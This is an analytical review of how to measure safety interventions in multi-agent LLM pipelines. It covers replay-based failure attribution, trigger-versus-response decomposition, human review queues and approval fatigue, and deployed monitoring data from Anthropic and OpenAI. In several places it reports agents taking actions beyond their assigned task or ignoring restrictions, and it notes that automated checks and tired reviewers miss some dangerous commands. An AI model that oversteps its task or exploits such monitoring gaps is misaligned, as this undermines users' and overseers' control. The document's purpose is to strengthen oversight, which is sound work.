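*Agents that Matter* compares attribution methods on four benchmarks. The agents work independently, exchange findings as equals, report to a central agent, or combine the last two. Rankings from leave-one-out and Shapley values correlated at 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that try many combinations. Leave-one-out did worst on office tasks where two agents had the same role. Removing either one changed little, so most agents got a value near zero, and the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

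The way agents were connected changed the results, and it did so differently for each kind of change. The study measured how evenly the effects were spread across agents, on a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally. These are the scores for PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft:

| Change to each agent | Agents exchange findings as equals | Agents report to a central agent |
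|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0.713 | 0.580 |
| Replace its model | 0.469 | 0.929 |

Removing agents had more concentrated effects in the system with a central agent, because the other agents can't do much without that agent. Replacing models there had almost equal effects across agents, since every role stayed filled. A ranking from one pipeline may therefore not apply to the same agents in another arrangement.

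Teams should also measure the same change they plan to make. When the researchers improved the instructions of a single agent, average success reached 44.2% if they chose the agent by the effect of removing agents and 48.0% if they chose it by leave-one-out with the improved instructions. Likewise, a team that plans to raise a check's threshold should replay runs with the higher threshold, not with the check switched off.

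A language model could not predict the effect of a change reliably enough to replace an actual run. On PlanCraft, its predictions for teams with some agents removed were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the smaller team failed.

### How well language models find the guilty step

Reading a transcript takes much less compute than replaying a run, so many researchers have tested whether a language model can name the step that caused a failure. The standard benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes them as runs by agents based on GPT-4o. In 2025, the best methods found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the exact step in 14.2%. Shah and Bonagiri and colleagues still cite the 14.2% figure, but newer models do much better.

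*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted current models directly. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested a method that selects the steps linked to the final result and removes repeated text before the model reads them. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 longer failures, in which the decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small ranking model on labelled failures.

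| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 35.7% |
| Who&When, all runs | Claude Sonnet 5.5, direct prompt | 28.3% |
| Who&When, all runs | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 46.2% |
| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with selected records | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
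| TraceElephant (natural failures) | RecordRoute | 27.1% |

The prompt can matter as much as the model. With a simple prompt, Sonnet 5.5 found the step in only 3.5% of the long runs in Luo and colleagues' test, while the older Sonnet 5 found it in 28.6% in Zheng and colleagues' test. The second figure is imprecise because the percentages imply that test had only 28 long runs. The gap between planted and natural errors matters more in practice, since a method that finds nine in ten planted errors may still miss most of the mistakes agents make on their own.

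These benchmarks label one mistaken step per run. They don't test whether a model can recognise a false alarm as the cause of a failure, or divide a loss between two checks. At current accuracy, a team could use a model's guess to choose which steps to replay first, but not as a substitute for replaying them.

### The cost of replay

For ten checks, leave-one-out needs 11 combinations, while exact Shapley values need 1,024, a number that doubles with each added check. At 50 runs per combination, that is 550 runs against 51,200. Shah reduces the number by sampling random orders and pairing each with its reverse, but the results are more uncertain.

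Replays can also reuse work. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) searches backwards from the last agent for the one whose correction would fix a failure. It keeps the saved outputs of all earlier agents and reruns only the changed agent and those after it. In the tax program example, replaying a decision about the finished program would rerun the tester and the manager's assembly but not the researcher.

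A team can also run fewer replays by combining them with predictions. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* starts with a predicted effect for every action, replays a random sample, and uses the observed errors to correct all the predictions by inverse probability weighting, as in the randomised experiments. Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 blocks lowers success by 5 points, and a team replays ten of them and finds an average drop of 8 points. The predictions were too low by an average of 3 points, so the team raises its estimate of the average drop across all 100 blocks to 8 points. The team must not adjust the predictions after seeing the replays.

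Replay can also help a team decide where it needs checks. In *CAIR*, Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) replaced each agent's output with a very different but valid one and measured how much the final output changed. Applying content filters only to the most influential agents reduced delay by 27%, with little effect on how well the filters worked. But a large change in the final output may be harmless, so ranking agents by influence doesn't measure lost success.

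### Outside actions and random variation

A replay can't undo a payment or a sent email. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real side effects. Liu and Li add that the text of a run is not enough to restore hidden state or outside services that have since changed. If the tax authority has updated its website since the recorded run, replayed research may find different rates. Running both branches at the same time keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies to the new website rather than the original failure.

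Even a perfect copy of the environment doesn't guarantee the same run. Model servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model produces when two are almost equally likely. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the consequences for small models solving school mathematics problems. At points where the model was uncertain, Matteson swapped one token for its closest alternative and estimated whether the original had helped or hurt.

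Two identical replays from the saved internal state disagreed on 9% to 23% of these estimates, mostly because one showed no effect. Most replay methods instead give the model the earlier text again, which added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Software that makes the computation independent of group size removed both kinds of disagreement.

Matteson found that the errors from feeding the model its own text again roughly cancelled out on average, so a team can mostly ignore them when estimating a check's average effect over a thousand runs. The errors can still matter when a team blames one block for one failure, so it should first repeat the replay without any change to see how much the results vary. Exact replay requires control over the whole system. Du and Chen fixed the model's weights, the environment and the tool versions, and ran requests one at a time on an otherwise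 idle server. With a hosted model, they can offer only statistical evidence.

### The choice of comparison

Every replay compares a step with an alternative, so the result depends on which alternative the team chooses. Suppose the tax pipeline succeeds in 80% of runs without a check on the notes, 78% if the check only adds a warning, and 70% if it blocks. Blocking loses 10 percentage points compared with no check, but 8 compared with a warning. If company policy requires some kind of check, the team can avoid only 8 of those 10 points.

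The choice is harder to see in a Shapley value, which averages over every combination of checks. In the example with checks A and B, half of the orders add A first, to a pipeline with no checks, where it loses 10 points. This accounts for 5 of A's 7 points. If the company would never run a pipeline without checks, most of A's share comes from a case it would never use.

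## Separating the value of detection from the value of the response

An intervention policy combines a trigger rule, which determines when to act, with a response, such as a retry, a block or a warning. Comparing the complete policy with a baseline that has no interventions tests both parts at once. The result can help a team decide whether to adopt the policy, but not whether to improve the detector or the response.

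### Splitting the effect in two

Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, give an identity for dividing such an effect. Let S(T, R) be the share of tasks that succeed with trigger rule T and response R. If a team replaces the old pair (T₀, R₀) with a new one (T₁, R₁), the gain is

S(T₁, R₁) − S(T₀, R₀) = [S(T₁, R₁) − S(T₀, R₁)] + [S(T₀, R₁) − S(T₀, R₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new rule when the new response is in place. The second is the effect of the new response under the old rule. The equation holds because S(T₀, R₁) cancels out, so both brackets have to use the same measurement of it, from the same tasks and agents.

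In the tax program example, suppose the old rule flags any notes that contain a web address, and the new one flags tax rates outside the usual range. The old response tells the coder to be careful, and the new one also names an official table of rates. The success rates are:

| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 60% | 66% |
| New rule | 62% | 76% |

The package gains 16 percentage points. If the team changes the response first, the response accounts for 6 points and the rule for 10. If it changes the rule first, the rule accounts for 2 and the response for 14. The split depends on the order because the two parts interact. Finding more wrong rates helps little until the coder knows where to look up the right ones.

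The Shapley value averages the two orders, assigning 6 points to the detection rule and 10 to the response. But a team that keeps the old response and can add only the new rule should expect 2 points.

### Why a detector needs a rival trigger

Most experiments compare a policy against no interventions, and the split is then uninformative because it depends entirely on whether the rule or the response is changed first. If the response is changed first, the rule still never fires and the new response is never sent, so S(T₀, R₁) equals S(T₀, R₀) and the identity assigns the whole gain to the rule. If the rule is changed first, it fires but triggers no response, so the whole gain is assigned to the response.

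A detector's value can be measured only by comparing it with another trigger for the same response. The alternative could be a random trigger, a constant one that fires at every step, or a simpler detector. Suppose a pipeline succeeds in 80% of runs without interventions, 82% when a detector triggers 100 retries per thousand runs, and 79% when the same number of retries are placed at random. The detector's choice of when to retry then adds 3 percentage points over random placement, while the whole policy adds only 2 points over no intervention, because random retries lower the success rate by 1 point.

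Matching the number of interventions across policies isolates the effect of where the detector triggers them. It also hides any benefit of intervening less often, so a team choosing between complete policies should let each one intervene at its normal rate.

Vasudev and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested their critic against random timing, and the critic had an advantage of 2 points. *JOVE* (2026) found a larger difference in a system that assigns models to the parts of a task and decides which outputs to verify. On a set of questions, the system beat the best random choice of outputs by 7.0 points under the same cost budget and time limit. However, the two methods could make different numbers of checks, and the system also uses the results of its checks to learn which models do well. The 7 points may therefore reflect better model assignments as well as better choices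 of which outputs to check.

### What published comparisons can show

Zhang and Chang mapped 348 studies that replaced one decision component of an agent, such as its tool selector or its failure monitor. They examined 94 comparisons and diagnostic results from 42 studies. Only 33 of these 94 results compared how well agents did on tasks they actually carried out. Most of the others either measured something narrower, such as whether a component picked the right tool, or relied on replays and simulations.

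Of the 33 task comparisons, 14 include an interval or a statistical test for the difference itself. Nine of those favour the new component, one favours the old one, three are inconclusive, and one shows that the new component did not do worse by more than a preset margin. The other 19 have only point estimates, and 13 of them favour the new component.

The evidence on detectors alone is thinner. Fifteen of the 33 changed a larger package, fifteen changed the rule and three changed the response. Zhang and Chang could confirm that the response stayed the same in only nine, only three of which report uncertainty.

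Zhang and Chang picked the 94 records by hand, so these counts don't measure the whole literature. They added 30 of the records to check claims in drafts of their own review, which could tilt the collection towards the review's conclusions. Language models helped code the records, and no second person coded them independently.

In some of the reviewed cases, changing only the response had a large effect. In the simulation *Containing the Cascade*, removing rollback left fault containment at 99.5% but cut task success from 83.3% to 2.6%. The RestartSmart experiment also changed only the response, using the same monitor for both kinds of restart.

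### Warnings with and without a way to recover

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested the two parts of a warning system in experiments on single agents. The monitor looks for tool results that arrive in the right format but can't be correct, such as a negative price. It learns rules from clean runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on with a note that names the problem and lists tools that could supply the information instead. The agent can ignore the note.

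In the main experiment, four models each attempted 80 tasks in which the researchers had planted such faults. Completion rose from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%), a gain of 17.2 points (95% interval 11.25 to 23.44). This reflects 62 recoveries and 7 disruptions, with the disruptions affecting a fifth of the runs that had succeeded at baseline. If the recovery and disruption rates stayed the same, the warnings would disrupt more runs than they recovered on tasks with a baseline failure rate below about 48%.

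Two follow-up studies, each with 57 tasks and two models, varied the timing and the content of the warnings. In the timing study, every warning contained a general caution and the list of tools.

| Study | Warning | Runs completed, of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | None | 26 |
| | On the result the monitor flagged | 33 |
| | On the next result that looked normal | 32 |
| | On every result | 46 |
| Content | None | 29 |
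| | On every result, without the list of tools | 30 |
| | On every result, with the list of tools | 43 |

Moving the warning from the suspect result to a later, normal one made no detectable difference. The correctly timed warning did 0.88 points better (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). The list of tools added 11.4 points (2.63 to 20.18), while a warning without the list did about as well as no warning.

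The timing result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only seven more runs were completed with correctly timed warnings than with no warnings, so better timing could explain only a small benefit. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate that a study of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more. The misplaced warnings also usually came soon after the fault, and they went to the same runs as the correctly timed ones, so the study didn't test whether the monitor chose the right runs to warn.

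Subtracting the 11.4 points for the list from the 17.2 points for the whole package doesn't give the monitor's share, because the two figures come from different tasks and the first comes from a system that warned on every result. Another experiment replaced the monitor with a simpler one, and 21 of 80 runs were completed instead of 25. But the simpler monitor's warnings also listed fewer alternatives, so both the detection and the response changed.

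Agents completed 13 more runs with constant warnings than with the monitor's warnings, but received about 600 warnings per model instead of 80 to 91. Panthi and Abdelfattah report no detected loss from using fewer warnings, but the 13-run difference is 11.4 percentage points, which the study was too small to detect reliably. Every run contained a fault, which favoured constant warnings because they had no healthy runs to disturb. In a separate test on clean runs, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 114, and overall there were five recoveries and five disruptions. Zhang and Chang suggest testing the monitor's choices directly by comparing its warnings with an equal number of random warnings with the same list of tools.

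In a further comparison, the warnings raised the number of completed runs from 29 to 53 out of 160 and increased the cost of running the models by 7%. A separate reviewing model raised the number to 35 and increased the cost by 498%.

### Crossing timing with content

Zhang and Chang recommend testing two trigger rules with two responses in all four combinations. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, although they measured consistency in role-play rather than task success. Language models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the portrayal faded over 28 turns. Reminders came either at fixed points or when ratings showed the character had drifted, and contained either the full character description or a short request to remember it.

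Across 800 conversations, drift-triggered reminders did no better overall than scheduled ones, and the interaction between timing and content was close to zero. The full description worked slightly better than the short request. Reminding only after drift didn't reduce the number of reminders, because the threshold was low enough to trigger at least as many as the schedule did.

In another 200 conversations, a second model used the ratings to write a correction for the behaviours that had faded. This slowed the drift by 87%, compared with 22% to 38% for the other reminders. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring may be more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it. The true benefit is probably smaller than 87%, because the corrections targeted the same questionnaire items that the researchers used to measure drift.

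### Equal risk, different best action

Many trigger rules act when the predicted risk of failure crosses a threshold. That risk is the chance of failure if the agent continues, but the value of intervening depends on how much the response would change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues measured this change in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They replayed simulated household tasks up to a chosen point and then ran each option from the same state: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert program, or quit. Success scored 1 and failure −1, with 0.05 deducted for a handover and 0.01 for each step. Quitting scored 0.

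Suppose two states have the same predicted failure risk of 0.82, and every option except quitting takes ten more steps:

| | Continue | Hand over | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A: the expert can still finish | −1.10 | 0.85 | 0 |
| State B: nobody can finish | −1.10 | −1.15 | 0 |

The best action is to hand over in state A and to quit in state B, but a rule that uses only the risk has to treat them alike. Zhang and colleagues measure the resulting loss as control regret, the average amount by which the chosen action scores below the best one:

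control regret = average of (score of the best action − score of the chosen action)

Handing over in both states gives a regret of (0 + 1.15) / 2, or 0.575. Quitting in both gives 0.425, and choosing correctly in each gives 0.

Better calibration doesn't solve this problem. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs it rates at 0.7 go on to fail. Rescaling the agents' own confidence ratings cut their calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, yet control regret stayed at 0.318. The same method left the regret of a separate failure predictor at 0.358. The rescaling changes the numbers but keeps the states in the same order, so any group of states that a threshold could pick out before, another threshold can pick out afterwards. (With a fixed threshold, rescaling does change behaviour, as it did for Vasudev and colleagues' critic.)

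Changing what the predictor learns to predict made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues kept the input and the learning method the same and changed only the target. They also repeated the test with an expert that stopped after two steps. These are the control regrets:

| Prediction target | Full expert | Two-step expert |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.232 |
| Score after a handover | 0.094 | 0.316 |
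| Scores for both continuing and handing over | 0.069 | 0.106 |

When the expert was capable, predicting the score after a handover removed most of the regret. With the two-step expert, predicting that score did worse on average than predicting failure, though the sample was too small to be sure. Predicting both scores was the only approach that clearly helped with this expert. A team that replaces its response may therefore have to retrain its detector, even if the agents and tasks stay the same.

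The advantage also appeared with a realistic response, a handover to GPT-5.4. On 300 new tasks, a rule based on predicted failure handed over 48% of runs and succeeded in 37%. A controller trained on the outcomes of all three options handed over 35% and succeeded in 45%. Its average score was 0.020, only slightly above the −0.010 for quitting after one step. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit.

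The gains were small where the response was weak. On mathematics and document questions, the intervention was to have the same model answer again, and regret fell by only 0.029 and 0.019 respectively. The interval for document questions includes zero.

Running the alternatives roughly doubled the time needed to collect training data. In a separate test with four options, running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where predictions were least certain, kept 92% of the benefit.

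### What downstream agents learn about an intervention

All these experiments used single agents, so the response affected only the agent whose work had triggered it, or its replacement. In a pipeline, the response also includes what downstream agents receive. If a check triggers a retry of the researcher's notes after the coder has started, the coder could receive the new notes without comment, a list of the rates that changed, or both versions with an explanation. Each of these responses to the same alarm may affect the final program differently.

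A list of recovery options also has to suit the agent that receives it. *Outcome Monitors* listed only tools that the warned agent could use. The coder in the tax program example may be unable to search the web, so its only way to recover may be to ask the researcher and wait.

Handoffs often leave out how certain the sender was. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how a doubtful decision can look reliable once an agent has turned it into a clean table or a complete command. In their small experiments, every model placed less unwarranted trust in earlier output when given an uncertainty signal. This doesn't show that more tasks would succeed, because a more cautious agent may also recheck correct work. Shi and colleagues also argue that a single confidence score leaves out the reason for the doubt. For example, marking the notes "80% certain"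 doesn't show the coder whether to check a rate or an exemption.

Passing information on doesn't ensure that the next agent uses it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) found that a model may repeat an operation even though the handoff message correctly records it as complete. Sun and colleagues found that a model may also ignore a restriction that the handoff still mentions. If a retry doesn't help, the team needs to know whether the coder received the correction and, if so, whether it was used. Otherwise, the team may replace a good detector when the fault lies in the handoff.

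The trigger rule can also change how much work the response has to redo. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places a limited number of checks in a graph of agents. If a check fails, the system rolls back to the last upstream checks and repeats the work done since. Each output's weight is the number of rounds since its agent was last checked, multiplied by the number of outputs it can affect, including itself. The exposure at any point is the summed weight of all the unchecked work that reaches it, and the method places checks to reduce the total.

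This version of the tax program example leaves out the manager's plan and assumes that every agent was last checked one round ago. The weights are 4 for the notes, 3 for the program, 2 for the test results and 1 for the final assembly. Total exposure is 30 without new checks.

| First check | Total exposure |
|---|---|
| Notes | 18 |
| Test results | 21 |
| Program | 24 |

Checking the program helps least because the notes still reach the tester directly. A check on the test results removes 9 units on its own, but only 5 if the notes are already checked. The method accounts for this overlap by recalculating the values after each choice. But exposure is only a stand-in for risk. It doesn't include false alarms or lost successes, so a team would still have to measure those in whole runs.

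To separate the value of detection from the value of the response, a team could test every combination of two trigger rules and two ways of informing downstream agents. For example, either the detector or a random rule could choose the retries, and the pipeline could send new notes with or without a list of the changes. The random rule should trigger as many retries for each agent as the detector does, not just the same total, because retrying the notes affects more agents than retrying the test results.

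If the runs are split evenly among the four combinations of trigger rule and response, the 3,100 needed to detect a 5-point effect with a fair coin are also enough to detect an average effect of that size from the trigger rule. Detecting a 5-point interaction, meaning a 5-point difference between the rule's effects under the two responses, would take about four times as many runs.

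## Deferral to people and evidence from deployed agents

When a reviewer approves a deferred output, the main drawbacks of deferral are the wait and the time the reviewer spends. The wait depends on the output's place in the dependency graph and on how many other outputs the reviewer has to decide on.

### Waiting on the longest path

Suppose the tax program pipeline has a fourth subagent, which writes a user guide from the manager's plan. The guide takes 20 minutes, while research, coding and testing take 60 minutes in sequence. The manager needs both branches before it can assemble the result, so the guide has 40 minutes of slack, or spare time. The other branch has no slack because it is the longest path through the graph and determines when the run finishes.

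If only one branch has reviews, they delay the run by

delay = max(0, total review time on the branch − slack)

With 30 minutes for each review, the delays are:

| Outputs held for review | Delay to the run (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Guide | 0 |
| Guide, twice | 20 |
| Notes | 30 |
| Notes and guide | 30 |
| Notes and program | 60 |

Reviewing the guide takes as much of the reviewer's time as reviewing the notes, but it doesn't delay the run. It does use up 30 of the 40 minutes of slack, so a second review of the guide would cause a delay. This is another case of interference, and a fixed penalty per deferral wouldn't account for it.

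When two branches are equally long, the manager waits for the slower review. Suppose each review is equally likely to take 10 or 50 minutes, an average of 30. Two reviews in series delay the run by an average of 60 minutes. Two reviews in parallel delay it by an average of 40, because at least one takes 50 minutes in three cases out of four. With five equal branches, the average delay is 49 minutes.

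Agents work so fast that a review can become the longest step in a run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the time the agent works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. A 30-minute review takes as long as about 40 of these turns.

### Reviewer queues

Parallel reviews overlap only if each has its own reviewer. Otherwise the outputs form a queue, and Little's law gives its average length:

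L = λ × W

Here λ is the number of flags (requests for a decision) that arrive per hour, W is the average time from a flag to its decision, and L is the average number of open flags. If six flags arrive per hour and each waits half an hour for a decision, three are open on average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes capacity limits for institutions that review AI output, uses the law to calculate the wait from the backlog. With 12 open flags and six decisions an hour, the expected wait is two hours.

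Little's law holds for any pattern of arrivals as long as the backlog doesn't keep growing, but it doesn't predict how W changes with the workload. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, uses a standard model in which flags arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average. With one reviewer, the model gives

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of flags the reviewer can decide per hour without a break. If a review takes 7.5 minutes on average, μ is 8.

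| Flags per hour | Average time to a decision | Flags open on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 minutes | 1 |
| 6 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| 7 | 1 hour | 7 |
| 7.5 | 2 hours | 15 |

At eight or more flags an hour, the backlog grows without limit. At six flags an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average time from 30 minutes to about 9.

When a reviewer is near full capacity, slightly more careful reviews cause long delays. If the single reviewer takes 8.5 minutes per flag instead of 7.5, the average time to a decision at six flags an hour rises from 30 to 57 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model of how long to spend checking AI output. Each extra minute of checking makes other tasks wait, so the reviewer checks an output only if its risk exceeds a threshold that depends on congestion.

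*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) splits the cost of sending a task to human experts into a fixed fee per task and a congestion cost that grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks in the queue. The usual fixed penalty per intervention accounts for the fee but not for congestion.

Adding agents can lengthen the queue of requests for human help. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team whose agents ask for help in proportion to the work they complete, and more often as the project's code deteriorates. Requests that the team can't handle in one work period carry over to the next. A team that doubles its agents' output therefore needs about twice as much time to handle these requests.

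A long queue can also turn deferrals into blocks. *SARC* requires the system to deny an action if no reviewer can decide while the action could still be reversed. The same check on the same output could then delay a task only briefly when the queue is short but make it fail when the queue is long.

### How one fault fills the queue

Suppose a reviewer can decide eight flags an hour and six usually arrive. A manager agent then sends a faulty plan to eight subagents, and a check flags all eight outputs at once. These flags take an hour to review, but the reviewer can take on only two extra flags an hour, so the backlog takes about four hours to return to normal. If the reviewer works in order of arrival, the 24 unrelated flags that arrive in those four hours wait an average of half an hour longer.

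A team that measured only the affected pipeline would miss most of this delay, because most of it falls on runs that never used the faulty plan. The delay also violates a common assumption in randomised experiments, that runs don't affect one another.

If the system recorded which agents read which outputs, as AIRLOCK does, it could group the eight flags and show the reviewer the plan first. One decision about the plan might then resolve all eight. Reviewing the flags in order of arrival could waste most of the hour, because the subagents would have to redo any approved outputs once someone noticed the faulty plan.

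When reviewers have more work than they can handle, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. The first two protect review quality by delaying some tasks.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers can also keep up by approving requests without reading them properly. This tendency, called approval fatigue, removes the delay but also most of the protection. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

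According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This difference suggests that users read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviews are useful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects those 10 and, by mistake, 20 harmless ones. An inattentive reviewer rejects 30 requests at random and has about a 26% chance of catching at least one of the 10. Both approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

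Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the display replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught just six commands that the automatic check allowed. They rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

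The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful with real projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either method would have stopped harmless ones. Even so, the decline over a session matters for pipelines, because more agents usually means more prompts per task. False alarms about the researcher agent's work could make the user less likely to notice a real problem in the coder agent's work.

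Fewer prompts don't necessarily save much time or improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decides | Prompts | Total time (seconds) | Actions beyond the task blocked |
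|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 142 | 59.6% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the participant | 10.0 | 120 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 129 | 39.6% |

When a model chose which actions to refer to participants, the number of prompts fell by 44% but the total time fell by only 16%, because participants spent longer on each prompt. The third group's time includes the time spent setting rules. Participants in that group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes comparisons with it less reliable.

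The second row also shows detection separately from response. Participants approved the actions that went beyond the task 46% of the time. A better detector could not have improved this result, because the model had already referred all seven of those actions to them. But some approvals may have been sensible. For example, 84% of the group allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight.

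Uninformative prompts are another problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. Some cases involved both. For example, a prompt may show the name of a script but not the files it will delete.

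Reviewing only the finished work avoids constant prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers took this approach and rarely watched agents in real time, which worked reasonably well because they delegated mostly small tasks. In a pipeline, downstream agents may already have built on an error by the time someone reviews the work.

Late reviews can miss errors too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. How the agent's work is presented also affects review. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps, and a redesigned display reduced the time they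 spent finding errors.

### What companies have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from real use, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4% for Claude Code is per action and comes from a two-stage check. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower stage reasons about each flagged action and clears most of them. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions, so the full check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

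Claude Code also checks work when a manager agent delegates it and again when the subagent returns its results. The first check has to happen before the subagent starts because the subagent treats the manager's instruction as the user's request, so a later check would count an unwanted task as authorised. The second covers everything the subagent did, in case something it read misdirected it. Anthropic does not report a separate false alarm rate for either check.

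OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether an action may go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex must respond to a denial by finding a materially safer path or asking the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed a decision and the reviewing agent denied seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

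The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of requests from real internal use. The remaining 0.9% includes justified denials, so it isn't a false alarm rate. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve every request. But they don't report how the denials affected the tasks, even when Codex found another way.

OpenAI also monitors its internal agents for signs of misaligned behaviour. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that out of tens of millions of recorded runs, about 1,000 conversations needed human review in five months, or about seven a day. Many of these came from deliberate tests. Automatic filtering keeps the number low. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a version with four automated layers before any human response.

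The table shows the unit behind each of the main figures.

| Account | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automatic check | Harmless actions | 0.4% blocked |
| Anthropic, one customer | Sessions | About 10% with at least one block |
| Anthropic, users interrupting the agent | Turns | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Trębacz and colleagues | All actions | 0.07% denied, 0.03% stopped for the user |
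| Ellis, on OpenAI's monitoring | Conversations | About 1,000 needed human review |

The interruptions in the third row are not all safety interventions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Approval figures also leave out users who have turned off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If the users most tired of prompts are the most likely to choose this mode, the 97% approval rate underestimates how many users have stopped reviewing actions.

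### From actions to whole runs

A low rate per action can still affect many runs, for the same reason that small false alarm rates add up along a chain. Anthropic reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and that each user prompt leads to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A session therefore has roughly 40 actions, and a pipeline of five agents that each do this much has 200. If events are independent, the share of runs with at least one is:

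| Event | Rate per action | 40 actions | 200 actions | 400 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm in Claude Code | 0.4% | 15% | 55% | 80% |
| Denial in Codex | 0.07% | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Codex stops for the user | 0.03% | 1% | 6% | 11% |

The first row probably overstates the share of runs with a false alarm. It predicts false alarms in 15% of typical sessions, but only about 10% of sessions at Gusto had any block, justified or not. Many actions, such as reading files, skip the check. Blocks may also cluster in a few sessions, Gusto's sessions may be shorter, or the check may have improved since Anthropic measured its false-alarm rate.

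*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If 0.4% of actions triggered a false alarm, only about 4% of ten-step runs would have one.

At the other extreme, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If each agent in a team of that size took one action a minute and 0.03% of actions paused for a person's decision, people would receive 18 requests an hour. If each reviewer could decide eight an hour, it would take at least three reviewers to keep the queue from growing.

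### Costs per completed task

No company appears to have published how much safety interventions reduce usefulness per completed task in a deployed pipeline of several agents. Measuring this would require comparing success, waiting time and discarded work across whole tasks, with and without the interventions.

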